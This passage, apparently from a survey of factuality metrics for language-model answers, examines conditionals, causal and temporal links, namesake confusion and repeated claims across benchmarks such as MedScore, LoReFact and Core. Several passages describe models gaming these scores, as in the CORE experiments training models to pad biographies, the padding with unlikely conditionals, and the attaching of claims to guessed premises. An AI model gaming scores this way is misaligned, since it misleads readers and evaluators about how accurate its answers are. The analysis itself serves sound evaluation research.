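One solution is to drop the assumption that a conditional is always true or false. In *Trivalent Conditionals*, Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2023) develop a theory with a third truth value. "If A, then B" is true if A and B both hold, false if A holds without B, and neither if A doesn't hold. Its probability is the chance that it is true, given that it is true or false, which is P(B | A). They show that this avoids Lewis's result.

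Conditional bets work the same way. Suppose a bet pays £1 if the trains stop, and the bookmaker refunds the stake if there is no strike. With the numbers above, a fair price is 20 pence. The chance of a strike affects how often the bookmaker refunds the stake, but not the fair price.

It is less clear whether people judge conditionals by P(B | A). Sikorski (2022) argues in *Rethinking the Acceptability and Probability of Indicative Conditionals* that the experimental evidence doesn't support this view well. This is a problem for a score meant to match readers' judgments, but an evaluator can still choose to reward accurate conditional probabilities.

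Such a score would ignore whether the condition makes any difference. If engineers are going to close the line on Friday anyway, P(B | A) is close to 1, but the strike sentence misleads passengers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* describes recent theories under which a speaker can assert a conditional only if the antecedent makes a relevant difference to the consequent. To apply such a theory, an evaluator would also need evidence about what happens without a strike.

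### Options for the evaluator

These theories suggest several ways to score the strike sentence. The table covers the case where the union called off the strike and managers could have run most of the trains if it had gone ahead.

| Treatment | Evidence needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Split into two claims | Whether there was a strike, and whether the trains stopped | 0 of 2 supported |
| Material conditional | Whether there was a strike during which the trains kept running | Supported |
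| Whole conditional as one claim | The operator's plans for a strike | Not supported |
| Consequent checked under the condition | Records of similar strikes | Not supported |
| Void if the antecedent fails | Whether there was a strike and, if so, whether the trains stopped | Not counted |

The first two results are bad. Splitting would give 0 of 2 even if the trains would have stopped, and the material conditional would make the sentence true whatever the operator had planned. The other three treatments are more reasonable, but they suit different kinds of sentences.

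**Checking the whole conditional** requires a source that establishes the link between A and B, such as the operator's strike plan or a clinical guideline. The condition doesn't have to come true. But the verifier needs instructions on how to read "if". Otherwise, it might reject the strike sentence because the trains ran on Friday, or accept it because there was no strike, even though neither fact shows what a strike would have done.

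**Checking the consequent under the condition** means looking only at cases where the condition held. For the claim "if there is a strike, the trains will stop", those cases are past strikes. If the trains stopped in two of the last ten, the evidence is against "will stop" but supports "may stop". The evaluator has to decide what share would justify an unhedged "will", and whether the earlier strikes were similar enough. A strike from before managers learned to drive the trains would be a poor guide.

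In medicine, this evidence might come from a trial whose participants met the condition, but such evidence can be hard to find. *Decide less, communicate more* (2026), a study of how clinical experts verify health claims from social media, reports that claims were often difficult to connect to clinical trials and that some were too underspecified to check clearly. A phrase such as "if the pain gets worse" is also underspecified, because a trial would need to define how much worse.

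TriQua includes a claim's condition in its search query, which should help it find evidence about the right cases. The partial credit that Liu and colleagues give suits conditional claims less well. If the verifier found that the trains would keep running and marked only "the trains will stop" as wrong, the sentence would get half credit for its condition. But the condition is only a supposition, so it should earn no credit.

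**Voiding the claim** when A fails is the simplest option for a prediction with a date. The evaluator waits until Friday, and scores the sentence only if there is a strike. This also works with stated probabilities. Let q be the writer's stated probability that the trains will stop if there is a strike, p the true value of P(B | A), and a the probability of the strike. With a Brier penalty that is zero for voided claims, the expected penalty is

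$$a\,[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)]$$

The best choice is still q = p, so the rule rewards honesty about the conditional probability. However, a writer can reduce the penalty by choosing conditions that are unlikely to come true. Factual precision has the same weakness here as when an evaluator drops hedged claims. A model could fill an answer with alarming conditionals about remote possibilities and almost never lose points for them. These conditionals wouldn't add any recall under F1@K, but they could still mislead readers.

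Voiding also works poorly for general rules. "If the river floods, the lower deck closes" describes a standing arrangement, and an evaluator can confirm it from the operator's rules even though nobody alive has seen a flood. Voiding it would discard a correct and useful statement. Even a flood may not settle whether the claim is true. If the operator once forgot to close the deck during a flood, that counts against a claim about what always happens, but not against a claim about what the rules require.

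Advice such as "If the pain gets worse, call a doctor" isn't a prediction, so a patient's later recovery can't show that it was wrong. The verifier needs a source that recommends the same action under the same condition. Checking the whole conditional therefore seems best for rules and advice. Voiding makes more sense for single predictions when there is no good evidence about what would have happened. Records of similar cases can help with both rules and predictions.

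### What MedScore changes

Huang and colleagues built MedScore to keep conditions attached to medical claims. To create their dataset, AskDocsAI, they collected 300 questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors reply. They then had Llama 3.1 405B expand the doctors' answers with explanations and some empathy, with instructions not to change the recommendations.

MedScore's extraction prompt describes the errors to avoid and includes eight examples, which GPT-4o drafted and the researchers corrected. GPT-4o-mini then receives each sentence with its context. Unlike VeriScore, which excludes advice, MedScore tries to turn it into a checkable statement. A command such as "Take ibuprofen for your pain" must be rewritten as a declarative sentence because medical sources rarely contain commands to a particular patient.

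In the paper's first version, from May 2025, two annotators labeled the claims from three of the answers. The table shows the average counts.

| Label | Meaning | FActScore | MedScore | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Has none of the errors below | 14 | 28 | 9 |
| Unverifiable | Recounts an event or comforts the patient | 21 | 6 | 0 |
| Hallucinated | Adds to the sentence or distorts it | 7 | 1 | 1 |
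| Incomplete | Lacks a necessary condition or modifier | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| Incorrectly structured | Has a form that is hard to check, such as a command | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Context-dependent | Contains a vague reference | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Redundant | Repeats another claim with minor changes | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| All claims | | 75 | 39 | 10 |

(A claim can have several errors, so the counts add up to more than the totals.)

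Only 18.7% of FActScore's claims were valid, compared with 71.8% of MedScore's. VeriScore had the highest share, 90%, but found less than a third as many valid claims as MedScore. These percentages could easily change with more data, because they come from only three answers and claims from the same answer tend to share the same problems. The annotators agreed reasonably well, with a kappa of 0.68.

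A claim that states a conditional's antecedent as fact belongs under "hallucinated", and one that states the consequent without its condition belongs under "incomplete". Both categories also include other errors, so the table doesn't show how often each extractor mishandled a conditional. MedScore reduced the share of incomplete claims from 23% to 10%, which suggests that its instructions helped but didn't solve the problem.

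A seventh category in the taxonomy, "omitted", covers important information that the extractor leaves out. Huang and colleagues estimate it by counting answers that yield no claims. VeriScore extracted no claims from 44 of the 300 answers and averaged 3.9 per answer, compared with 13.6 for MedScore and 28.6 for FActScore. A pipeline that skips conditional advice makes no errors in extracting it, but can't detect when the advice is dangerous.

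The choice of extractor greatly affected how factual the AskDocsAI answers seemed. The next table shows the average share of claims that passed, depending on what the verifier used.

| Basis for the verdict | FActScore claims | MedScore claims | VeriScore claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's own knowledge | 32% | 70% | 82% |
| Own knowledge of OpenBioLLM, a medical model | 84% | 95% | 94% |
| The doctor's original answer | 81% | 93% | 94% |
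| Passages from medical texts | 45% | 63% | 65% |

The gap between FActScore and VeriScore is 50 percentage points with GPT-4o as the verifier, but only 10 with OpenBioLLM. Huang and colleagues explain that OpenBioLLM accepted most of the invalid claims, whereas GPT-4o was better at rejecting them. So a lenient verifier can hide extraction errors, while a strict one lowers the text's score because of claims the text doesn't contain.

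They also say that VeriScore overestimates factuality because it extracts fewer claims, which makes the denominator smaller. But leaving out claims raises precision only if those claims would have failed more often than the rest. The averages also exclude answers without claims, so VeriScore's average covers a somewhat different set of answers.

VeriScore's lead over MedScore didn't hold on a second dataset, PUMA, which contains short answers written by Yahoo! Answers users. With GPT-4o as the verifier, 82% of MedScore's claims passed, compared with 78% of VeriScore's and 35% of FActScore's. VeriScore found no claims in more than half of these answers.

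None of these scores has a human benchmark for whether the claims are medically correct, so the highest score isn't necessarily the most accurate. But FActScore's 32% is very likely too low, because the AskDocsAI answers closely follow what verified doctors wrote. The experiments also don't separate the effect of conditionals from the effect of other errors. Vague references and reports of conversations were at least as common among FActScore's claims as missing conditions.

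### Conditional advice in newer medical prompts

Several medical pipelines from 2026 have explicit rules for conditionals. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) extracts subject-relation-object triples, and its prompt requires the extractor to keep any "if" or "when". One example is ("Drug A", "reduces X when", "taken with food"). The sentence about rare tests could become ("they", "may recommend a specialist if", "the tests are rare or uncommon"). This triple keeps both the hedge and the condition, and leaves one claim to check instead of three.

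*Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) uses a prompt to extract atomic facts from medical evidence, and these facts help to build the criteria for judging answers. The prompt lists "If X, then Y" statements as a type of atomic fact, so a conditional can stay whole. But it also includes the instruction to "deconstruct complex sentences into single, standalone premises", which could still lead a model to separate the two halves of a conditional. This error would be in the criteria, so it could affect the score of every answer to the question.

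*DischargeBench* (2026) evaluates AI systems that explain hospital discharge instructions to patients. Its extractor has to split compound statements, and the prompt's example is a patient who should take metoprolol once a day and not stop it suddenly. This split is safe because both instructions apply to the patient, but splitting "If you get chest pain, call an ambulance" would separate the action from its condition. The prompt reduces this risk somewhat by asking for symptoms "and what to do about them" in a single item, which suggests that the symptom and the action belong together.

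*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) turns advice about one patient into a general rule. In its example, an answer says to keep an 80-year-old "NPO" (without food or drink) until doctors have ruled out a risk of stroke. The extractor rewrites this as a rule for any patient with a suspected TIA, a brief attack with stroke-like symptoms. No published source discusses this 80-year-old, but the verifier can look for a guideline on patients with a suspected TIA.

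The rewriting also changes the condition by removing the patient's age and adding the suspected TIA, which must come from elsewhere in the case. If age mattered, the advice could be wrong for this patient even though the general rule was correct. The pipeline labels facts about the patient, such as a brief episode of left-sided weakness, as "context" and doesn't check them against medical sources. So if an answer mistook a migraine for a TIA and gave the standard advice for a TIA, the rule would pass even though it didn't apply to the patient. To catch this error, an evaluator would have to check separately whether the case meets the rule's condition.

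## Checking the links between claims

A text can be false even if every claim extracted from it is true, as when the bridge answer wrongly gives rust as the reason for replacing the cables. *LoReFact* (Xie, Zheng et al., 2026) gives another example: "Because Mars has a smaller mass than Earth, it rotates slower than Earth." Mars does have a smaller mass and rotate slightly more slowly, but mass doesn't directly determine how fast a planet spins. That depends on factors such as the angular momentum the planet acquired as it formed. If an extractor returns the two facts without the "because", the sentence gets full marks.

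Other kinds of link can fail in the same way. The sentences below are invented, and each separate fact in them is assumed to be true.

| Link | Sentence | What is false |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Traffic fell because the toll rose. | Traffic fell because a factory closed. |
| Order | The toll rose, and then traffic fell. | Traffic fell first. |
| Contrast | Although the bridge has steel cables, it has survived every storm. | Steel cables don't make storms more dangerous. |
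| Identity | Ann Reed, born in 1890, designed the bridge. | A different Ann Reed designed it. |

### Two people in one biography

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) is an early study of identity errors. In its main example, Llama 2 13B wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to a man known for American football. Each fact in the biography matches one of the two men's Wikipedia pages, so the biography has a FActScore of 100% even though it describes a person who never existed.

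Their alternative, D-FActScore, groups the facts before checking them. Two facts belong to the same group if a reader with no other knowledge might think they concern the same person. The evaluator matches each group to one person in Wikipedia and checks its facts only against that person's page. The Hanley facts form a single group, so the birth year and the year of death can't both pass.

Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people share and had models write biographies from retrieved Wikipedia passages. Annotators then scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

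| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would identify | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. According to Chiang and Lee, Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, while Tulu was better at distinguishing between people with the same name.

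An automatic version that used GPT-3.5 to group the facts was too lenient. It gave Llama a D-FActScore of 86.4, a drop of 9 points, whereas the annotators had found a drop of 16. Current models may confuse namesakes less often than these older ones, but FActScore would still miss the error whenever it occurred.

D-FActScore cannot detect a false causal link between claims. Chiang and Lee acknowledged this, giving the example of a sentence that attributes Tokyo's population of 14 million to the height of Mount Fuji. They left such errors to future work.

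### LoReFact

LoReFact is a dataset for testing whether evaluators detect false links. For each of 1,080 questions on 36 topics, GPT-4o wrote ten true claims and ten false ones. It then joined some of them into statements that each had to contain an error, either a false link between true claims or a link involving a false claim. Finally, it wrote an answer that included those statements.

Annotators labeled every statement with a link in these answers, including links that GPT-4o had added without being asked. This produced 5,706 labeled statements of four types:

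- **Causal** (3,358): one claim is the cause or result of another.
- **Conditional** (1,551): the truth of one claim depends on a premise in another.
- **Temporal** (473): one event comes before, after or at the same time as another.
- **Concessive** (324): one claim is true despite an apparent conflict with another, as with "although".

Two annotators agreed in 92% of cases. If this figure refers to the true-or-false label, kappa is about 0.77.

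Xie and colleagues also built an evaluator, LoRe-Factcheck, which splits each sentence into atomic claims and checks them as other pipelines do. In parallel, GPT-4o identifies which type of link the sentence contains, if any. The evaluator searches for evidence on that link, and five language models vote on whether it holds.

Let C be the share of a sentence's atomic claims that are true, and let L be 1 if its link holds and 0 if it doesn't. A sentence without a link scores C. A sentence with a link scores

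$$\alpha C + \beta L, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

Xie and colleagues set both weights to 0.5, so the Mars sentence scores 0.5. A text's overall score, called LoReFactScore, is the average of its sentence scores.

SAFE gave the answers an average score of 93.0, VeriScore 93.3, and Factcheck-GPT, a similar pipeline, 89.2. LoRe-Factcheck gave them 59.2 with its link check and 89.0 without it, so the low score comes almost entirely from that check.

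The size of this gap depends on the weights. With the verdicts fixed, the score falls linearly as β rises, from 89.0 at β = 0 to 59.2 at β = 0.5. It would be about 77 at β = 0.2 and about 41 at β = 0.8. Counting the link as one more claim would give the Mars sentence 2/3 instead of 1/2. The experiments provide no reason to prefer any of these choices over the others.

The errors were also planted. Of the 5,706 statements, 4,429 (78%) are false, so any evaluator that can detect false links at all should score these answers low. The result shows that the other pipelines miss false links, but it doesn't show how much they overrate ordinary answers.

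Some of the planted statements are also unlike anything a person would write. One example in the generation prompt says that if mass distribution affects a planet's rotation more than total mass does, then Venus rotates extremely slowly. (Both halves are true, so the sentence would even be true as a material conditional.)

### How accurate are the verdicts?

LoRe-Factcheck found 80% of the statements that contain links. The table shows how often it correctly identified the type of link, and its reported accuracy in judging whether the link holds.

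| Link | Type accuracy | Factuality accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 82.1% | 77.0% |
| Conditional | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| Temporal | 72.1% | 68.1% |
| Concessive | 70.1% | 64.8% |
| All | 78.7% | 73.7% |

These accuracies are less impressive than they look because the dataset is unbalanced. According to the paper's formula, factuality accuracy is the share of correct verdicts among statements whose type the system got right. An evaluator that always answered "false" would score about 78% on this measure, which is better than 73.7%.

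However, the published percentages don't fit the formula. The system identified the type correctly for 227 of the 324 concessive statements. No whole number out of 227 gives the reported 64.81%, but 210 out of 324 does, and the other three types show the same pattern. The table therefore seems to divide by all statements of each type, rather than only those whose type the system identified correctly. If a verdict counted as correct only when the type was correct too, the system's verdicts were right for roughly 94% of the links it had classified correctly, far better than always answering "false".

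The overall figure doesn't show which reading is right. Separate accuracies for true and false links would be much more informative, because always answering "false" would get every true link wrong.

Some of the system's mistakes involved conditionals. It accepted a statement that seasonal temperature variations would "completely disappear" if the Earth's axis had no tilt. Removing the tilt would reduce these variations, but "completely" makes the statement false. In another case, the system treated "when" as a time marker, although the annotators took it to introduce a condition.

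Xie and colleagues also tested the evaluators on 50 real statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website. SAFE missed 60% of the links, VeriScore 78%, Factcheck-GPT 48% and LoRe-Factcheck 6%. The first three had each missed at least 96% on the generated answers. LoRe-Factcheck gave the statements an average score of 40, compared with 58 to 61 from the other evaluators. That gap of 18 points was down from about 33 on the generated answers.

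This is better evidence that the problem occurs outside synthetic text. But the researchers chose these statements because they involve links, and PolitiFact tends to examine doubtful statements. The lower score also isn't necessarily more accurate, because the comparison doesn't include the accuracy of the verdicts on these statements.

### True events in a false order

Errors of order can be harder to detect because a text may contain no linking word. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give the example of Mike, who was violent before Amy broke up with him and went out with John. If a text puts Amy's outing with John first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence, even though every event in the text happened.

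The MontageLie dataset contains 1,303 instances based on summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events in chronological order. An algorithm then shuffled the events, and the model wrote a new text one event at a time, with instructions to present each event as happening after the previous ones.

Each summary has four altered versions, which differ in how many pairs of events are in the wrong order. The shuffle degree is the share of all pairs that are reversed, where a list of n events has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. It is 80% to 90% in the easiest version and 5% to 15% in the hardest. With ten events, the hardest version reverses three to six of the 45 pairs.

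Human checks of 200 altered texts suggest the method worked. At every level of difficulty, at least 96% of the texts had a different meaning from the original, and at least 98% kept the core events intact.

Zheng and colleagues report AUC, the probability that an evaluator scores a true summary above an altered one. Guessing gives 50%. FActScore reached 50.5%, as expected of a method that checks each fact separately. Three methods that check whole sentences reached 52% to 57%.

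Asking a language model to judge the entire text worked better, but still not well. The best judge, GPT-4o-mini, averaged 64.2%, falling from 68.8% on the easiest versions to 58.6% on the hardest. So a judge given the whole text can still overlook the order of events. All the judges were small or are now old, so current models may do much better.

The proposed remedy, DoveScore, separates events from descriptive facts such as "Octopuses have three hearts", for which order doesn't matter. It checks all of them against the source, then sorts the supported events twice, once in the source's order and once in the text's.

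Let E and D be the numbers of events and descriptive facts, and let E_c and D_c be the numbers that the source supports. The order score O is 1 minus the shuffle degree between the two sorted lists. The published formula then simplifies to

$$\text{DoveScore} = \frac{E_c \cdot O + D_c}{E + D}$$

If the order is right, O is 1 and DoveScore equals factual precision.

DoveScore reached an average AUC of 65.3%, almost 15 points better than FActScore but only one point better than asking the same model to judge the whole text. On the hardest versions, it did slightly worse than the whole-text judge (57.9% against 58.6%).

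The formula helps explain this. Suppose an altered text has eight events and two descriptive facts, all supported, but reverses three of the 28 pairs of events. It scores about 0.91. A true summary of the same length would score 0.90 if the verifier wrongly rejected one event, so a single verifier error can rank the true summary below the altered text.

DoveScore also treats every reversed pair as equally serious. Reversing the order of Mike's violence and Amy's outing changes who seems to be at fault, but reversing two unrelated events might not mislead anyone.

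### Restoring links that the extractor lost

In *VeriFact*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how often extractors lose links in ordinary answers, which neither LoReFact nor MontageLie shows. They ran SAFE's extractor on answers to 14 real user prompts and had four annotators examine the 451 extracted facts. On average, the extractor produced 24.5 facts per answer and missed 1.24 facts about timing, causes or conditions.

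In addition, 12.7% of the extracted facts were incomplete, about half of them because a condition was missing. For example, one answer said the price of gold could drop by 20% to 50% or more if demand for gold jewelry disappeared, but SAFE extracted the drop without the condition.

These counts suggest that LoReFact's 30-point gap may have little effect on an answer's overall precision. If an answer has 24.5 extracted facts and a precision of 0.90, adding 1.24 missing links as ordinary claims would lower its precision only to 0.86, even if all the links were false. However, the sample is small, and explanatory or argumentative answers probably contain more links.

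VeriFact tries to restore the missing links. It starts with SAFE's facts and marks the parts of the answer that they cover, leaving words such as "afterward" or "due to" unmarked. Three language models then check whether the unmarked words signal a relation of time, cause or condition that no extracted fact covers. If any of the three finds one, a model writes an additional fact that states it.

A single model agreed poorly with the annotators about what was incomplete or missing (average kappa 0.33). The three models' combined positive answers included 85% of the missing facts that the annotators had marked. Combining the answers also produces more false alarms, which Liu and colleagues consider harmless because the added facts should still match the answer. But an unnecessary fact may repeat one already on the list and so be counted twice.

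VeriFact reduced the number of missing facts from 1.22 to 0.76 per answer and the share of incomplete facts from 57% to 23% on answers chosen because SAFE often made these mistakes on them. GPT-4o counted the mistakes, although it was also one of the three models that looked for missing links. This probably didn't matter much, since a version of VeriFact without GPT-4o also left 0.76 facts missing per answer.

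VERIFY, an extractor that produces fewer and longer facts, missed only 0.51 per answer. Larger claims therefore avoid part of the problem that VeriFact has to repair. VeriFact doesn't look for contrasts, so it wouldn't restore one wrongly drawn with "although".

When annotators corrected incomplete facts by hand, 24.9% of the corrected facts received a different label. The number of supported facts fell sharply and the number of contradicted facts rose, so the incomplete versions had made the answers look more factual than they were.

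The more recent pipeline in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) also restores missing relations of time, cause and comparison. It uses a small model, Llama 3 8B, for all the extraction steps.

Liu and colleagues also measure whether answers leave out important facts, including explanations. Their benchmark, FactRBench, has 1,096 questions, each with a set of reference facts, and recall is the share of those facts that an answer covers. In one example, a user asks why English is not the official language of the United States. The model replies that the country has no official federal language but gives no reason, so its precision is 100% and its recall 34%. F1@K would penalize the answer only for having too few supported claims, so adding unrelated supported facts could offset the penalty even if the explanation were still missing.

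Recall depends heavily on the reference facts. For 649 questions, these facts come from answers by four language models, and for the other 447 they come from people's answers on Reddit. GPT-4o's recall was 77% on the first group and 17% on the second. It had an advantage on the first group because some of the reference facts came from its own answers. Mistral-123B had no such advantage, but its recall still fell from 67% to 17%.

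### Which evidence supports a link?

Once a pipeline has extracted a link, the verifier needs to know what would make it true. *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy, 2025) distinguishes between causing, preventing, enabling and intending. "The company ran a campaign to boost sales" describes an intention, so it can be true even if sales fell. The "because" in the bridge answer also gives people's reasons. Planning documents from 1974 would be good evidence for that link, but an inspector's report of rust would not be enough.

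Evidence often describes a chain of events instead of the exact link in the claim. In one of Rebboud and colleagues' examples, the claim is that a vaccine prevented infection, and the evidence is that the vaccine triggered an immune response, which blocked the virus. Under their rules, the two steps together imply that the vaccine prevented infection.

This works only if causes can be chained, an assumption they acknowledge is disputed. A falling rock may cause a hiker to duck, and ducking may save the hiker's life, but it would be odd to say that the rock saved the hiker. A verifier that follows such rules mechanically could accept a false causal claim.

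### Did the writer claim the link?

A writer who uses "because" claims a cause explicitly, but in many texts readers have to infer one. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) gives the example "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." Readers usually assume that the fight came first and contributed to the decision. If John had already decided before the fight, the sentence is misleading even though he did both.

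A good argument for counting such implied links is that readers form the same false belief whether the writer states the cause or only suggests it. If the score covers only explicit links, a model could avoid a penalty by deleting "because" and placing the two facts side by side. D-FActScore already scores text by how readers would understand it, since the Hanley biography never says outright that the swimmer and the footballer were the same man.

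However, writers can deny an implied link without contradicting themselves. "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her, but not because of the fight" makes sense, whereas adding the same denial to "John decided to break up with Marilyn because of the fight" produces a contradiction. Readers may also infer different things from the same sentence, so an evaluator could blame a writer for something few readers would have inferred.

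A borderline case in LoReFact is the statement that ocean acidification has accelerated coral bleaching and that, "meanwhile", reef fish have declined sharply in affected regions. Xie and colleagues count LoRe-Factcheck's failure to find a causal link between the two as an error. But "meanwhile" normally means only that two things happened at the same time, so finding no causal link is also defensible.

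Chan and colleagues propose having a language model list the inferences readers are likely to draw from a claim. The evaluator would verify each inference and score the claim by the share that pass. They don't test this method, and they acknowledge that the model might invent irrelevant inferences. The score would also depend on how many inferences the evaluator requests, because a sentence has no fixed number of implications.

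It seems better to include explicit links in the factuality score and report implied ones separately as potentially misleading. An evaluator could limit the implied links to those that most readers infer independently. These would probably include the link between the fight and the breakup, but perhaps not the one about the reef fish.

### What checking links costs

Pipelines that check every claim are already slow. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods such as FActScore and VeriScore can take more than 100 seconds per response. VeriFact adds several rounds of model calls to find and repair facts, and its developers warn that it may be too slow for real-time use.

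LoRe-Factcheck needs about 110 model calls per text, at a cost of $0.32. For a text with n sentences, m of which contain links, and an average of k claims per sentence, the number of calls is roughly

$$2 + 2n + 5m + nk$$

A text with 15 sentences, six links and three claims per sentence takes 107 calls. Finding the links takes 15 calls and the five-model votes take 30, so checking links accounts for less than half of the total. Using one verifier instead of five would save 24 calls but might make the verdicts less reliable.

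Judging whole sentences can avoid much of this computation. ElementCheck always gives its verifier the full sentence, including connectives such as "because" and "although". With GPT-4o-mini, Wang and colleagues measured an average of 26 model calls per response for ElementCheck, 45 for VeriScore and 125 for SAFE. However, they acknowledge that their method only partly covers broader causal reasoning and evidence spread over several paragraphs. It would be a poor fit for MontageLie, where the error is often in the order of the sentences.

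A single verdict on a sentence also doesn't show whether a fact or the link is wrong. A pipeline could keep its separate claims and add one check of the full sentence whenever it contains an explicit linking word. In the example with six links, this would take only six more calls than checking the claims alone, because a word list could find most of the sentences. The list would miss implied links, and words such as "since" and "while" would cause some false alarms, but the added check should catch a false "because" like the one in the bridge answer.

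## Claims that repeat or rest on one another

Factual precision weights every claim equally, even when one repeats or depends on another. A single fact or mistake can therefore count several times.

### Counting one fact four times

Song and colleagues found that SAFE's extractor had turned one statement about Longwood House, Napoleon's last home, into four claims:

1. Longwood House is a place.
2. It is a Napoleonic museum.
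3. It is one of the best Napoleonic museums.
4. It is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world.

If claim 4 is true, the other three must be true as well. Suppose the statement is true and the answer also contains two false claims. Precision is 1/3 if the statement counts as one claim, but 4/6 if it counts as four.

The same split can also lower a score. If Longwood House is not a museum at all, and the answer's other two claims are true, splitting reduces precision from 2/3 to 3/6. In general, repeating a claim moves precision toward 1 if the claim is true and toward 0 if it is false.

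Repeating a supported claim can raise both the precision and the recall in F1@K, because each repeat counts as another supported claim, including toward the target K. If 8 of an answer's 10 claims are supported and K is 20, F1@K is 0.53. Restating one of the supported claims ten more times raises it to 0.90.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained models to exploit this weakness. They wrote two bad biographies for each of five people, one full of trivial facts and one that repeated easy facts and listed alternatives for uncertain ones. They used Mistral 7B to generate more examples in both styles, then trained Mistral and the much older GPT-2 on these examples.

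Mistral's ordinary biographies had a FActScore of 54.0%, compared with 83.0% for its biographies made up of trivial facts and 78.0% for its repetitive ones. Even GPT-2 reached 82.2% with trivial facts, but its repetitive biographies scored only 35.4%, probably because a model has to generate a true fact before repeating it can raise the score.

### Selecting claims that add something

Their remedy, Core, works between extraction and verification. It selects some of the extracted claims, and the verifier checks only those. Let x_i be 1 if Core selects claim i and 0 if it doesn't, and let w_i be the claim's weight. Core then solves

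$$\text{maximize } \sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to } x_i + x_j \le 1 \text{ if claim } i \text{ entails claim } j \text{ or the reverse}$$

A further constraint requires that at least a chosen share of the selected claims follow from the text. Small language models judge whether one statement entails another. The choice of model made little difference to the scores, which correlated at 0.98 or higher across three models.

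Core can keep only one of the four Longwood claims, because every pair is linked by entailment. With equal weights, it could keep any of them, including "Longwood House is a place". It therefore gives more weight to informative claims, using a list H of things that are true of almost any subject, such as "X exists" or "X is a person":

$$w(c) = \min_{h \in H} \, -\log P(c \mid h)$$

Here P(c | h) is the probability that a model gives to claim c given only h. Suppose these probabilities are 0.99, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.01 for the four claims. With natural logarithms, the weights are about 0.01, 2.3, 3.9 and 4.6, so Core keeps the last and fullest claim. Counting only distinct units, as TriQua does, would remove exact duplicates but keep all four of these claims, because they differ.

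The weights also discourage a model from asserting contradictory claims so that one of them is right. If a text says that a coin landed heads and also that it landed tails, one of the two claims will pass, so precision will be 50%. Core would instead select the combined claim "The coin landed heads and tails", which is so improbable that it outweighs its parts, and precision would be 0. This works only if the extractor lists the combined claim.

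The table shows the scores of Mistral's texts with and without Core.

| Subject and base method | Core | Ordinary text | Trivial text | Repetitive text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | No | 54.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% |
| | Yes | 49.6% | 36.2% | 21.9% |
| Geography, FActScore | No | 79.9% | 86.7% | 84.9% |
| | Yes | 78.3% | 53.7% | 32.7% |
| Medicine, SAFE | No | 83.4% | 83.6% | 87.3% |
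| | Yes | 71.3% | 4.2% | 1.8% |

The bad texts always scored higher than the ordinary ones without Core and always lower with it. In another test, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies, then padded them with trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the falsified versions scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but they never did with Core.

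Ordinary medical answers also lost 12 points. Some loss is expected because Core keeps the most specific version of a claim. If Longwood House is a museum but not one of the best, counting all four claims gives 2/4, while Core gives 0/1. Scoring larger claims loses partial credit in the same way.

Core's score also no longer measures accuracy alone. The score for GPT-2's trivial biographies fell from 82.2% to 0.7%, although the verifier had accepted most of their claims. A text full of truisms can therefore score about as badly as one full of falsehoods. That makes sense when developers train a model on the score, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a text contains errors.

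### One mistake or five?

Claims can also depend on each other without repeating anything. Suppose an answer says that the bridge opened in 1922, when it actually opened in 1932. The writer then uses the wrong year to work out four more claims:

- The bridge was already open when the county's first buses ran in 1925.
- It is older than the railway bridge, which opened in 1928.
- It was 52 years old when engineers replaced the cables in 1974.
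- It had its hundredth anniversary in 2022.

All four are false. If the answer's other five claims are true, precision is 5/10. But the writer made only one independent mistake, and would probably have got everything right with the correct year.

| What the evaluator counts | Score | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim | 5/10 | Readers who may rely on any one statement |
| Only claims that don't derive from another | 5/6 | Comparing what models know |
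| Every claim, judged as if its premises were true | 9/10 | Finding faulty steps in reasoning |

A reader who takes only the anniversary from this answer ends up with a false belief, wherever the mistake began, so 5/10 is the right score for that reader. An editor would care more that correcting one year makes the rest easy to correct.

Counting every claim when comparing models penalizes a model for elaborating on an error. A model that gave the wrong year and stopped there would score 5/6, even though it gave no more correct information about the bridge.

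An evaluator who leaves out derived claims should do so whether the premise is true or false. Otherwise, if derived claims count only when the premise is true, a model can score well by guessing. For example, a model might state a year that it has a 50% chance of getting right, along with four claims derived from it. If the year is right, all five claims count as supported. If it is wrong, only the year counts, as one unsupported claim. On average, 2.5 of 3 counted claims would be supported, which is a precision of 0.83. Models would learn to attach as many claims as possible to doubtful premises.

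### A guarantee for the whole response

These scores all describe a finished text. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, instead remove claims until the text meets a chosen standard. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from labeled examples to keep the error rate below a chosen level.

GPT-4 answers a question, splits its answer into claims and gives each claim a confidence score. The program removes every claim that scores below a threshold, and GPT-4 merges the rest into a shorter answer. The most effective confidence score came from sampling five more answers to the same question and counting how many contained the claim.

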